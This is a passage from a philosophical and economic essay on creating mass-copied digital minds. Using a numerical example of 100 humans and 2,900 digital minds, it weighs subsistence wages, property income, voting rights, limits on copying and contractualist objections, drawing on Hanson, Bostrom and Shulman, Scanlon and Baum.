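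Hanson granted in his Extropy article that few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages. But he expected values to change, because copying passes on a person's values much more reliably than raising children does. Those willing to copy themselves at low wages would soon make up most of the population. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. He expected emulations to give up spending on anything that didn't raise their long-term productivity, but not to become as poor as possible, because those who made copies just to have more of them would eventually lose out to better investors.

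The argument also assumes that emulations can do most jobs and borrow money for their hardware, and that nobody forcibly stops them from copying themselves. Those willing to copy must also be too numerous to conspire to keep wages up, a condition that could fail in some trades. Hanson suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, much as a software company can charge far more for a program than another copy costs. A family with a rare skill could keep its wage high until another family learned it.

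Hanson also assumed that emulations would come before AI systems with human abilities. He told io9 that, at the pace AI researchers had reported to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match humans in most areas. AI has advanced much faster than that, but the wage argument applies to any mind that can do the job and costs little more than its hardware to copy.

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A post on Econlib about Hanson's work calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries. That history seems to count against the argument, but the post accepts that the model would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. One reason output has outgrown population is that children take so long to raise, a delay that copying would remove.

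For pay to hold up as digital workers are added, the supply of land, energy and equipment would have to keep pace with the supply of workers, and copies can multiply faster than any of these. New workers are also new customers, and wages in the United States have risen over two centuries of enormous population growth, but draft horses are a closer comparison. Motor vehicles increased the amount of hauling that people paid for, yet most horses were no longer worth the cost of their feed because an engine did the same work for less.

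### Income from property

If wages fall to the cost of hardware, existing people can still live on what they own. Hanson mentions stocks, bonds, real estate and patents. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he expects that most humans will have to retire once renting an emulation costs much less than keeping a human alive, but that they will live comfortably on their investments.

How well each person did would depend on how much of their income came from work and how much from property. Suppose one of the 100 people gets all her 100 units from land and shares, a second gets 60 from work and 40 from land, and a third gets all 100 from work. If the wage for a human's work falls to 1 unit, the first person's welfare stays at 10 or more, the second's drops to 6.4 and the third's to 1. The third may not survive, because tenants would be ruined by higher rents. A plot that houses and feeds one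 person could hold the hardware for a great many emulations, so landowners would grow richer by charging what the emulations' owners were willing to pay.

Investment could more than make up for lost wages if the economy grew as fast as Hanson imagines. Savings that doubled every month along with the economy would grow 128-fold in seven months. In the Extropy article he therefore advised people to spread their wealth over many assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. He also suggested that financial institutions let people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. People with no assets would have nothing to invest, and Hanson thinks that any charity for them might consist mainly of the chance to become an emulation.

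Bostrom is less optimistic. In *Superintelligence*, he considers a future in which most humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by medicines and entertainments they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group guide to the book, argues that biological humans would do quite well if they had some capital, didn't multiply too much, and protected their property from theft and fraud, and that these risks are fairly small. But the risk of losing property depends on who makes the law, which could change once digital minds take part in politics.

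### When the new minds can vote

If everyone has a vote under addition, the 2,900 digital minds can outvote the 100 humans and pass a law dividing all the resources equally. Everyone then has a welfare of 2.24, and each human loses nearly nine points.

Humans who foresee such a vote will agree to addition only if they think it unlikely. If *p* is the probability of the vote, a human's expected welfare under addition is 11 − 8.76*p*, which exceeds 10 only when *p* is below about 11 per cent. Delaying the vote doesn't help much. A person with 50 years left to live, who gains one point a year before the vote and loses 7.76 points a year after it, comes out ahead only if the original terms last more than 44 years.

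*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies the same problem in human politics. In one example, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes less than absolute monarchy. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore refuses the constitution. Addition corresponds to the constitution in this example, and equal sharing corresponds to democracy. Clubs face a similar choice when they consider admitting members who will then vote on whom else to admit.

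Their general model also shows how addition might survive. An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that enough people prefer to it would not last. Suppose that every new copy would also be entitled to an equal share. After the 2,900 minds had voted to share everything, any of them could make copies, which would reduce everyone else's share. If numbers doubled monthly, the population would grow from 3,000 to 15,000 in less than two and a half months, and everyone would have 1 unit, which is what the minds had before the vote. If they were patient enough to look that far ahead, they would have little reason to hold the vote. They would have a much better reason if they could also stop further copying, so a reliable limit on copies would protect the humans from a copying race but also make it more worthwhile for the minds to outvote them.

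The outcome depends heavily on whether the new minds get a vote or only a veto. Suppose they can't vote but can strike. If they strike, the humans go back to 100 units each, and the minds stop running because nobody pays for their hardware. If all 3,000 individuals then bargain, the Nash solution gives each human 103.2 units and a welfare of 10.16, and each mind 1.61 units and a welfare of 1.27. Humans who expected a strike would still agree to create the minds, because they would keep a little of the gain.

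### Votes for copies

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. In the example, one human could keep 1 of her 121 units and spend the other 120 on copies who shared her opinions. If these copies could vote and the 2,900 workers couldn't, she would control 121 votes against 99 and could take everybody else's resources. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, to make mass copying less tempting, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as anyone else.

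Hanson expected that one man, one vote might need substantial changes, and thought that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* worked out a version of this idea in which a person and all their copies would form a single "citizen unit" with one vote and one guaranteed basic income, however many members it had. The unit would have to support any new copies out of its own budget, so nobody could gain votes or public money by copying themselves.

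Whether this protects the 100 humans depends on which of them were copied. If all 2,900 minds are copies of one person, that family has one vote and the other 99 humans can block equal sharing. If each human has 29 copies, there are 100 families, and the copies outnumber the original in every one. If each family decides its vote by majority, equal sharing wins 100 to 0. The humans could keep control by casting their families' votes themselves, but then the copies would have no say.

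Another commenter pointed out that no clear line separates an exact copy from something more like a child, so the law would have to specify when a member could leave and form a new unit. The first commenter suggested a yearly quota of departures tied to economic growth, with applicants waiting in suspended animation if necessary. Commenters also disagreed about whether units could kill their own members. One asked how the law could forbid abuse if it allowed killing, since one member could always threaten another with death. The proposal prevents a fight over votes, but it gives whoever controls a unit great power over the minds inside it.

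### When humans change their minds

Humans could also lose their position without anyone breaking the agreement or outvoting them. The original terms require digital minds who are content to work for 1 unit each, but people might deliberately create minds who want more. Someone who uploads herself will want her upload to keep her desire for freedom. A widow who commissions a replica of her husband may find it unconvincing if it doesn't mind being property, and a lonely person may want a digital friend who is free to refuse the friendship. Minds who began as willing servants might also come to value independence after reflecting on their lives or modifying themselves.

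If digital minds asked for pay or for the right not to be switched off, many humans might think they deserved it. Digital minds could also gain rights without a general decision, if a court ruled that an existing statute covers some of them or a government gave them legal personality for convenience, as it does with companies. These rights would be hard to take away.

In the example, the humans might first let the minds own everything they earn. Each mind would then have 1.72 units, and the humans would be back to 100. If they later gave the minds the vote, equal sharing could follow.

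| Arrangement | Each human | Each digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Addition as agreed | 121 units, welfare 11 | 1 unit, welfare 1 |
| New terms after a strike | 103.2 units, welfare 10.16 | 1.61 units, welfare 1.27 |
| Minds own their earnings | 100 units, welfare 10 | 1.72 units, welfare 1.31 |
| Equal shares after a vote | 5 units, welfare 2.24 | 5 units, welfare 2.24 |

Purely selfish people would never make these concessions out of sympathy. But a small change in their motives would be enough, since someone who gives others' welfare more than about 1/310 of the weight of her own would prefer equal shares to addition. If a majority could amend the agreement, 51 people who had come to care about digital minds could decide for the other 49. If amendments required unanimity, one selfish person could stop the rest from correcting an injustice they all recognised.

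Digital minds could want the humans' resources even if they had ordinary human values. If a small group of people each needed a trillion dollars to live well, most societies would help them up to a point, and some might hope that the group would gradually die out. Digital minds might see biological humans the same way if the same resources could support many more digital lives.

Digital minds might also have reasons to be generous to humans, who would be their ancestors and creators, and perhaps a rare species worth preserving. But in the example, generosity would mean letting humans keep 12,100 of the 15,000 units, or 81 per cent. In a society thousands of times richer, the same holdings would be a negligible share of the total. Humans would therefore be safer if digital minds gained power only after society had become very rich, though the minds would have to live under the old terms until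 then.

### Limiting the number of copies

Addition gives the humans 2,100 extra units in total, so if a remedy used up more than that, they would do better to create no digital minds. They would give up less for protection that might fail. If enforcement left a 5 per cent chance of equal sharing, each human would be willing to give up at most 12.7 of the 21 units gained.

A limit on copying could take the form of a fixed quota, licences or a tax. In the Extropy article, Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copies to forbidding them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax would work well against the race for jobs. If creators had to pay about 0.71 units for each mind and the 100 humans shared the revenue equally, creators would stop at 2,900 minds and each human would have 121 units, as planned in the original terms. Hanson noted that such a tax would take from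 poor copies to pay people who were relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might provoke them to revolt.

Enforcing any limit would require finding hidden copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to monitor even privately owned computers, and would need such powers anyway to stop people from secretly imprisoning or mistreating digital minds. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard all other memories of the search. Inspections would have to be frequent, because if one illegal copy doubled every month, there would be 64 copies after six months and 4,096 after a year, more than all the legal minds in the example. That many copies would be hard to hide, though, because they would need 4,096 units to run.

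Punishment would also be difficult, because a threat to delete an offender won't deter a group of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

Hanson doubts that restrictions would hold. He told io9 that the further a minimum wage was above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might require draconian enforcement. Places that imposed such rules would also be at a disadvantage. If most countries were cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few that weren't, and those few would soon dominate the world. If places with 1 per cent of the world's output doubled it every month while the rest doubled theirs every year, the fast-growing places would have the larger economy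 within eight months.

### A single authority

If one country can undermine a limit, the limit has to apply everywhere. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture is a past example, since people adopted it under competitive pressure and nobody chose the change as a whole. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could in principle stop such pressures, and finds it hard to see how anything else could.

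Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* why someone might want to stop the mass production of digital minds. According to the summary in the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he argues that evolution doesn't guarantee progress and that even good things which evolved in the past may not survive selection in new conditions. If minds without consciousness turned out to be the best at earning wages, they could replace all the others and leave an advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit. When readers of the guide discussed how to stop a few enthusiastic copiers from eventually filling the world, one concluded that enforcement would most likely require a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single authority at the top of the world order. Another remarked that any system becomes feasible once someone assumes a monopoly on power that can enforce any law.

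Rival powers might achieve something similar with what Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to enforce an agreement between them. Each party needs to trust that the other hasn't hidden a weakness in the system. They could build it together in a form that both can understand, or the less skilled party could design it and the more skilled party inspect it. The second method fails if the less skilled party can't design a capable enough system. A working treaty bot could carry out terms that no written contract could specify, such as a promise to treat digital workers decently. Copying it exactly would keep its commitments from changing over time.

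For the 100 people, such a system could bring the risk of a later vote below 11 per cent, the level at which adding the minds becomes worthwhile. But the 2,900 minds would be permanently bound by terms that others had agreed before the minds existed, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could enforce tyrannical rule as easily as minority rights. They recommend against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. A bargainer who wants lasting security has to give up some freedom to reconsider. Treaty bots also do little to help people reach an agreement, since someone can still hold out for better terms.

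### Shared law and separate territories

Hanson puts more trust in ordinary law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbours to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. It doesn't matter much what the neighbours want, as long as they have to trade for it.

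In the Extropy article, Hanson had explained why a powerful majority might respect such a law. Short people, for example, could plot to kill all tall people, but they know that another group, such as blond people, might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. Hanson therefore recommended letting emulations live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and thought it especially unwise to treat them as property. His advice implies that humans would be safer if they gave up some of the control that made adding digital minds attractive to them.

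Shared institutions give the minds a reason not to seize human property by force, but they don't stop a majority from changing the law. The institutions may also change faster than humans can cope with. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening as often as in the past, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Hanson thinks a typical emulated office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human. If such a society had one revolution for every century its members experienced, humans would live through one about every five weeks, or 500 in fifty years. Even if their property had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each revolution, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving all 500.

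Separate territories would avoid the problem of votes. Humans might govern Earth while digital minds governed everywhere else. Each group could trade with and visit the other, but not vote in its elections. But nearly all the resources would be beyond Earth. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could quickly outgrow one without it and leave it powerless in any conflict. The humans would then depend on their neighbours' restraint, as small countries often do now.

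### Minds designed to keep the agreement

Creators could instead try to make minds who want the terms to last. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI to have particular motives, and they say people should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. In the example, fewer than half of the minds would need to be loyal, because the humans would have a majority of the 3,000 votes if 1,401 of the 2,900 minds sided with them.

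Designing the minds to be loyal takes few resources and works even if they can vote. It would be harder with emulations, who start out with human desires, than with AI systems that people design from scratch. Selection also works against loyalty, because if the terms leave any room for copying, minds who care more about multiplying than about keeping the agreement will increase their share of the population. Creators who want loyalty to last therefore still need a limit on copies. It would also be a moral problem if loyal minds had bad lives, since their approval would then show only that the design had worked.

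### Hanson's case against delay

Hanson argued in the Extropy article that a ban without a world government would only delay emulations until some other country developed them, and that people might still make copies in secret even under a world government. Computers would keep getting cheaper and faster during a long delay, so the first few dozen people to upload might fill almost every job with billions of copies before anyone else could compete. The change would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of war and unrest. For both reasons, he thought it might be better to speed up work on uploading.

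These are stronger objections to banning the technology than to limiting copies. A quota on copies of each person would prevent a few early uploads from taking every job, and need not delay the first emulation. It would slow growth, however, and Hanson thought that an unrestricted transition would raise total wealth so much that almost everyone could gain, though he was much less confident that they would. For that to happen, investors would need to recover a large share of emulations' wages through loans, and most people would need to have diversified their assets beforehand. Those who hadn't would ask politicians to compensate them, and he noted that politicians had often failed to find such mutually beneficial deals.

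## What the bargain shows about whether such a future is good

The 100 people refuse replacement and impoverishment because each of them would be worse off. A total utilitarian can accept this and reply that it shows only what 100 selfish people want. Their refusal counts against her view of what is good only if it has some moral weight of its own.

### What a refusal counts for

Under impoverishment, each human's welfare falls from 10 to 1 while 14,900 digital minds gain lives worth living. Total welfare rises by 14,000, but no one receives that total, and the new lives don't compensate any human for her loss. Rawls complained that utilitarians overlook this "separateness of persons". Giving each person a veto respects this separateness, because only the person who would bear a loss can agree to it.

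A veto also removes the need to add up welfare across people. Each bargainer compares two outcomes on her own scale, so nobody has to work out how a human's pleasure compares with a machine's. Armstrong said total utilitarians must make that comparison.

But people refuse things for bad reasons as well as good ones. A slave owner would veto abolition, and a selfish rich man would veto a tax to feed the starving. In the bargain, these refusals have the same effect as a refusal to be killed. Gauthier's condition rules out the slave owner's veto, because he gained his position by force, but not the rich man's if he came by his money honestly. So a refusal shows that someone expects to lose, and we need a further reason to think that imposing the loss would be wrong.

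### Power and missing seats

Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. Such weighting could also leave humans badly off. Suppose digital minds had come to own nearly everything, so that the 100 humans held 1 unit each and 2,900 digital minds shared the other 14,900. If the humans asked for more, the minds would refuse, and the humans would stay at a welfare of 1. Anyone who thinks the humans' veto settles what is right when humans own the resources must also accept that the minds' veto settles it here.

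One could defend the humans' position on the ground that they are human. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone considering this defense to look first at how people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups. They suggest testing any arrangement against two principles. Under these principles, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they are made of different materials, and even if they came into existence in different ways. An emulation would then have the same status as the person it was made from.

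Another defence is that people may favour members of their own community, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But digital minds who worked as advisers, administrators or personal assistants would belong to the community too. Humans might have closer ties to them than to strangers in distant countries.

Minds that nobody has created yet have no power and take no part in the talks. In *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius and Andersson ask who belongs to the "we" whose agreement is supposed to justify a principle. They think the question doesn't arise in the same way for theories like those of Hobbes and Gauthier, because any rational person, reasoning alone, should reach the same principle. That may be true of a general rule such as "nobody may lose by the agreement", but what each person gets under the rule still depends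 on who takes part. When 2,900 digital minds joined the talks by going on strike, each human's share fell from 121 units to 103.2.

The affection of existing people may not make up for digital minds' absence from the bargain. Rawls at first relied on similar affection to protect future generations. A grandfather cares about his son, who cares about his own daughter, so the grandfather has a reason to consider her too. Arrhenius and Andersson object that the daughter then counts only because somebody cares about her, and not as a free and equal person. Digital minds might not get even this indirect consideration, since a woman who gives her copies no weight has no reason to consider their copies.

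### Scanlon's contractualism

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases right and wrong on agreement without assuming that people are selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. While a selfish bargainer gives reasons to others only to get what she wants, Scanlon's parties want to be able to justify themselves to one another for its own sake. They know who they are, so this wish, rather than a veil of ignorance, makes them consider other people.

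The two approaches lead to different results when a small sacrifice would do a lot of good. Suppose a human with 121 units could give 3 of them to a digital mind with 1. Her welfare would fall from 11 to 10.86, and the mind's would rise from 1 to 2. A selfish bargainer would refuse. One of Scanlon's parties might also object at first, but she would withdraw her objection once she saw that the mind had a stronger objection to going without them.

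Scanlon's parties compare objections one at a time, and nobody may object on behalf of a group, so a thousand small complaints do not outweigh one large one. This rules out impoverishment, which would leave each human 10 points worse off than addition would. Of the digital minds, 2,900 would have a welfare of 1 in either case, and the other 12,000 would never exist under addition, so none of them has a complaint to weigh against the humans'.

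Equal shares for 100 humans and 2,900 digital minds are a harder case. Compared with addition, each human loses 8.76 points and each mind gains 1.24. A human has the stronger complaint, however many minds there are, if the strength of a complaint depends on how much someone would lose, but a mind has the stronger one if it depends on how badly off someone would be, because a mind has a welfare of 1 under addition and nobody has less than 2.24 under equal shares. Scanlon looks for the reasons that anyone in a given position would have, such as poverty, physical harm or lack of free choice, and a mind living on 1 unit can cite poverty.

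Small sacrifices can also add up. If the human gave 3 units to each of 29 minds, she would have 34 left and a welfare of 5.8. Each gift would raise a mind's welfare by one point and lower hers by no more than about a quarter of a point. Together, though, the gifts would lower her welfare by more than 5 points, which is more than any one mind would gain. Since Scanlon's test applies to general principles, she could cite her total loss when objecting to a principle that required every gift.

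People can object to a rule for reasons other than welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive if nine people in ten keep off it. People could reasonably object to a rule that let only a privileged racial minority walk on it, even if the alternative was that nobody could. The rule would be disrespectful because it would treat race as a relevant reason for deciding who may walk there. Similarly, a digital mind could object to having to live on the minimum merely because it ran on hardware, even if a lottery would have left just as many individuals equally poor.

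### Scanlon's view and people who do not yet exist

Some of Scanlon's defenders hold that we owe justification to everyone who will exist, but not to people who merely could exist. On this view, nobody wrongs the 12,000 extra minds by not creating them. But a mind that people do create could reasonably reject a principle that left it with a life barely worth living, and its creators could not excuse themselves by saying it would otherwise never have existed.

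That is a serious objection to addition, where 2,900 minds have lives of roughly this kind. Every selfish human would accept terms that each of those minds could reasonably reject. Paying the minds more would help only a little. If they kept everything they earned, each would have a welfare of 1.31, and the humans would be back at 10. If 1.31 is still too low, any acceptable terms would leave the humans worse off than they would be without digital minds, so selfish humans would create none. The principle would then prevent the minds from existing, which its defenders can accept because they think nobody is wronged by not being created.

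Corey Katz agrees that people deciding what to do should ignore the fact that their choice affects who will exist, but he doesn't think it follows that breaking the resulting principle wrongs the person the choice brings into existence. Whether that person is wronged depends, in his view, on the reasons of the actual people involved. A mind that was glad to be alive, and could not have existed on better terms, might then have no complaint of its own.

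### Decisions that come before any procedure

Both the bargain and Scanlon's test begin with a decision about who counts. Baum (2017), in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point about proposals to build AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. These proposals appeal to designers who don't want to impose their own values. Baum argues that designers can't avoid doing so, because they first have to decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. The procedure can't settle these questions, because it can't start until those decisions have been made. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to let them have it.

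The result can depend largely on who counts. Baum mentions a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing human abilities. If only present-day humans count, an AI system that followed their views might prevent enhanced successors from existing. If the successors count too, their desire to exist is a reason to allow them. Giving an equal say to each copy of an AI system that can copy itself could let the copies control everything, but Baum compares excluding them for that reason to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

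People's views are also difficult to determine, because different methods give different answers. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI system that watched her drive would conclude that she valued speed, while one that asked her would conclude that she valued saving energy. Similarly, someone might say that digital workers deserve good lives but always hire the cheapest ones.

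People's attitudes to time are just as hard to determine. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the rates at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods. Differences that large would change the bargain. The woman in the earlier example has 50 years to live, gains one point a year until the digital minds vote for equal shares, and loses 7.76 points a year afterwards. If she doesn't discount the future, she will accept addition only if the vote is more than 44 years away. At a yearly rate of −6 per cent, the vote has to be about 48 years away, and at 10 per cent a little over 20. At an infinite rate, she will accept addition however soon the vote comes, as long as she gains something first.

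Minds that don't exist yet can't answer questions or be observed, so somebody has to speak for them, and choosing that person is another ethical decision.

Even when everyone's views are known, there may be no single best way to combine them. The French philosopher Condorcet described the basic problem in 1785, and it could easily arise here. Suppose three people rank three policies as follows.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
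|---|---|---|---|
| Wary of digital minds | None | A few, well paid | Many, on the minimum |
| Wants digital minds to flourish | A few, well paid | Many, on the minimum | None |
| Wants cheap labour | Many, on the minimum | None | A few, well paid |

Two of the three prefer no digital minds to a few well-paid ones. Two prefer a few well-paid minds to many poor ones, and two prefer many poor ones to none. Whichever policy they adopt, a majority would prefer another.

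They could try to break the deadlock by asking how strongly each person feels, but then they would need a way to compare those feelings between people. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade at all. One person might insist that nobody may create a mind that can suffer, and another that nobody may stop her from copying herself. If both values have infinite weight, adding them up cannot settle the conflict.

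Baum concludes that whether we count future people or AI systems can matter more than whether we follow society's views or a moral theory. The example supports this, because a utilitarian who counted only the 100 existing people would choose addition, just as those people do when they bargain.

### Armstrong and Hanson on a crowded world

Armstrong and Hanson disagreed in an online discussion about the value of a crowded future. Hanson had forecast that, without much regulation, emulations would multiply until they earned only enough to keep running. When someone asked how that future compared with life now, he replied that it sounded good to him. It would add trillions of emulations with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist and live about as well either way. Since he assumed that the humans would not lose by it, selfish bargainers would have no reason to object.

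When Hanson told Armstrong that he seemed to think the lives of most animals, and of most humans in history, had not been worth living, Armstrong answered that he would rather those lives had been better than that there had been more of them. Suppose that existing people's shares are safe and 1,000,000 units are left over for digital minds. They could support a million minds with one unit each and a welfare of 1, or 10,000 minds with 100 units each and a welfare of 10. A total utilitarian prefers the million, because their total welfare is ten times as large. Armstrong's remark suggests he would prefer the 10,000. Hanson had compared the crowded world only with a world without emulations, and that comparison doesn't show which of these he would choose.

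Hanson attributed to Armstrong the view that most past lives were not worth living. On that view, Hanson argued, Armstrong had to regard people like himself as rare exceptions, and might wonder whether his own existence justified all that his ancestors had suffered. Hanson thought Armstrong would also want to slow change enough to keep people like himself in charge.

Armstrong's answer doesn't imply that past lives were not worth living. Someone can believe that a medieval peasant's life was worth living and still prefer fewer, better lives. Another answer in the discussion was that a moral theory needs to guide choices about the future but doesn't have to evaluate the past. Armstrong also denied that he wanted to preserve people like himself. To avoid Hanson's future, he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, academics, men, white people or any copy of himself. He wanted a great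 deal of change towards more freedom, excitement and fun.

He also wanted to avoid a world full of death. Hanson had already argued that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death if we define death broadly, but that people in it need not often feel terror. How they felt would depend on their psychology and on how they thought about coming to an end.

Some people think death is bad even for someone who doesn't fear it. Suppose a computer could run either one mind for a year or 8,760 copies for an hour each, always at a welfare of 1. If we add up the welfare in each moment, the two options are equally good. But if each deletion is also a loss, and that loss outweighs the value of the one hour each copy gets, running the copies is worse than leaving the computer empty.

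In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown their children. He says that foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers often despised the ways of industrial society, yet we would advise both to study their descendants' lives before rejecting them. He asks readers to consider what emulations would enjoy, take pride in and criticise about us. If someone does this and still wants to disown them, Hanson says he can't confidently call that person wrong.

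### Whether wanting to live shows that a life is worth living

In his advice, Hanson gives a lot of weight to what emulations would think of their own lives. If they wanted to go on living, that would seem good evidence that their lives were worth living. But even for humans, this evidence is not conclusive. In the discussion with Armstrong, a 56-year-old translator couldn't tell whether the good in her life so far had outweighed the bad. If somebody offered to create another person to live the same life, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. But she didn't want to die, because she had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and dying would probably be very unpleasant. Another commenter knew several people who thought their lives were not worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

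Wanting to live is still some evidence that a life is worth living, because people with good lives are more likely to want it. To take invented figures, suppose 98 per cent of people whose lives are worth living want to continue, and so do 60 per cent of people whose lives are not. If we first think there is a 50 per cent chance that a stranger's life is worth living, and then learn that she wants to continue, we should raise that chance to about 62 per cent. Now suppose engineers design digital minds so that 99 per cent of them want to live, whether their lives are good or bad. If we again start at 50 per cent, learning that one of these minds wants to live should not change our estimate.

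Selection is different from design. Hanson expected copying to favour people who value life even when it is hard or short. Some people may do so because they really do enjoy life more than others, and if selection favoured them, the emulations' testimony would still be some evidence that their lives were good. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom considers whether happiness would help emulations work harder, and notes that selection might favour people who like working and that emulations need not suffer injuries.

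Hanson has a fairly cheerful view of life at subsistence. He says that most humans who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves. An emulation might have to work long hours, but it need never be hungry, cold, ill or in pain, and its surroundings could look luxurious to us. He also gives the example of a master sushi chef who lives for his craft. As long as the chef is warm, healthy and well fed, being rich would make little difference to him, because he spends most of his time at work.

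A commenter answered that emulations would enjoy luxury only as long as it didn't distract them, because competitors who cared only about work would drive out the rest. Hanson thought that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. Caplan writes on Econlib that the threats he expects creators to use are a reason to think Hanson overstates how good these lives would be.

Another of Hanson's readers suggested that employers would prefer emulations who were terrified of deletion, because fear would make them work hardest. Shulman's superorganisms would instead gain an advantage from having members who accepted deletion calmly. If the reader is right, competition would favour minds that spent their lives afraid of dying, and their desire to live would be strong partly because their lives were bad.

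What a mind's desire to live shows also depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, the desire is at best a clue to how the mind feels. If welfare is getting what one wants, then a mind that wants to live benefits from living. Shulman and Bostrom note that some versions of this second theory count a desire only if the person endorses having it, or if it comes with feelings such as joy and stress. They think designers could probably meet these conditions too. Some philosophers hold that only the person living a life can decide whether it has value. If this applied to designed minds, a manufacturer could make any life valuable by designing the mind to believe that it is.

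Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to design a mind's preferences so that it consents to its situation. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and a digital mind. First, programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and they have no natural default to fall back on. Second, an engineered child might have buried desires that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could be more unified. The second difference answers the worry that the mind is secretly unhappy, but a contented mind might still have a life with very little in it.

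At subsistence, even a small mistake about welfare can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each digital mind in the example wants to live but has a welfare of −0.1. Total welfare is then 810 under addition, −1,390 under impoverishment and −1,500 under replacement, compared with 1,000 with no digital minds. Addition stops being an improvement once the minds' welfare falls below about −0.03. A total utilitarian would need to measure welfare more precisely than anyone can in humans to be confident that a large population of poor minds is good.

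### What each side must accept

Anyone who thinks the bargain settles what is right has to accept that a vast, happy population has no claim to exist. Suppose 100 existing people could create a billion digital minds with a welfare of 1,000 each, and that this would take a hundredth of a unit of resources from each human. Each human's welfare would fall from 10 to 9.9995. All 100 would refuse, and on this view their refusal would settle the matter.

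Scanlon's defenders agree that refusing to create digital minds wrongs nobody, because merely possible people have no complaint. But Scanlon grants that what we owe to one another is only part of morality, so his defenders can still regard the refusal as a great waste. They can also object to creating miserable minds, which selfish bargainers would do whenever they benefited.

Critics who count possible people equally have to accept that existing people may owe enormous sacrifices. In the example, the humans would owe nine-tenths of their welfare, or their lives, to minds that did not have to be created. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that many people would prefer to give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. For addition to rank above impoverishment, each human's welfare would have to count more than 12 times as much as a digital mind's. If every digital mind had a welfare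 of 10 instead of 1, it would have to count more than 120 times as much, so no fixed multiple would protect existing people in every case.

A critic could avoid the sacrifice by holding that giving away one's own property is admirable but optional, and that taking other people's is wrong. She would then agree with the bargainers that existing people may refuse. She could also say that digital minds have claims only once they exist. But if creating them would oblige humans to hand over everything, humans have a reason never to create them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used a similar argument against creating beings with greater moral status or a greater capacity for well-being than humans have.

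Someone unsure which side is right might not have to choose. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that such a person should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if she thinks digital minds would probably make better use of everything. They point out that people already think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Humans would then keep their share because others were generous or uncertain, and could lose it if those others became sure the resources would do more good elsewhere.
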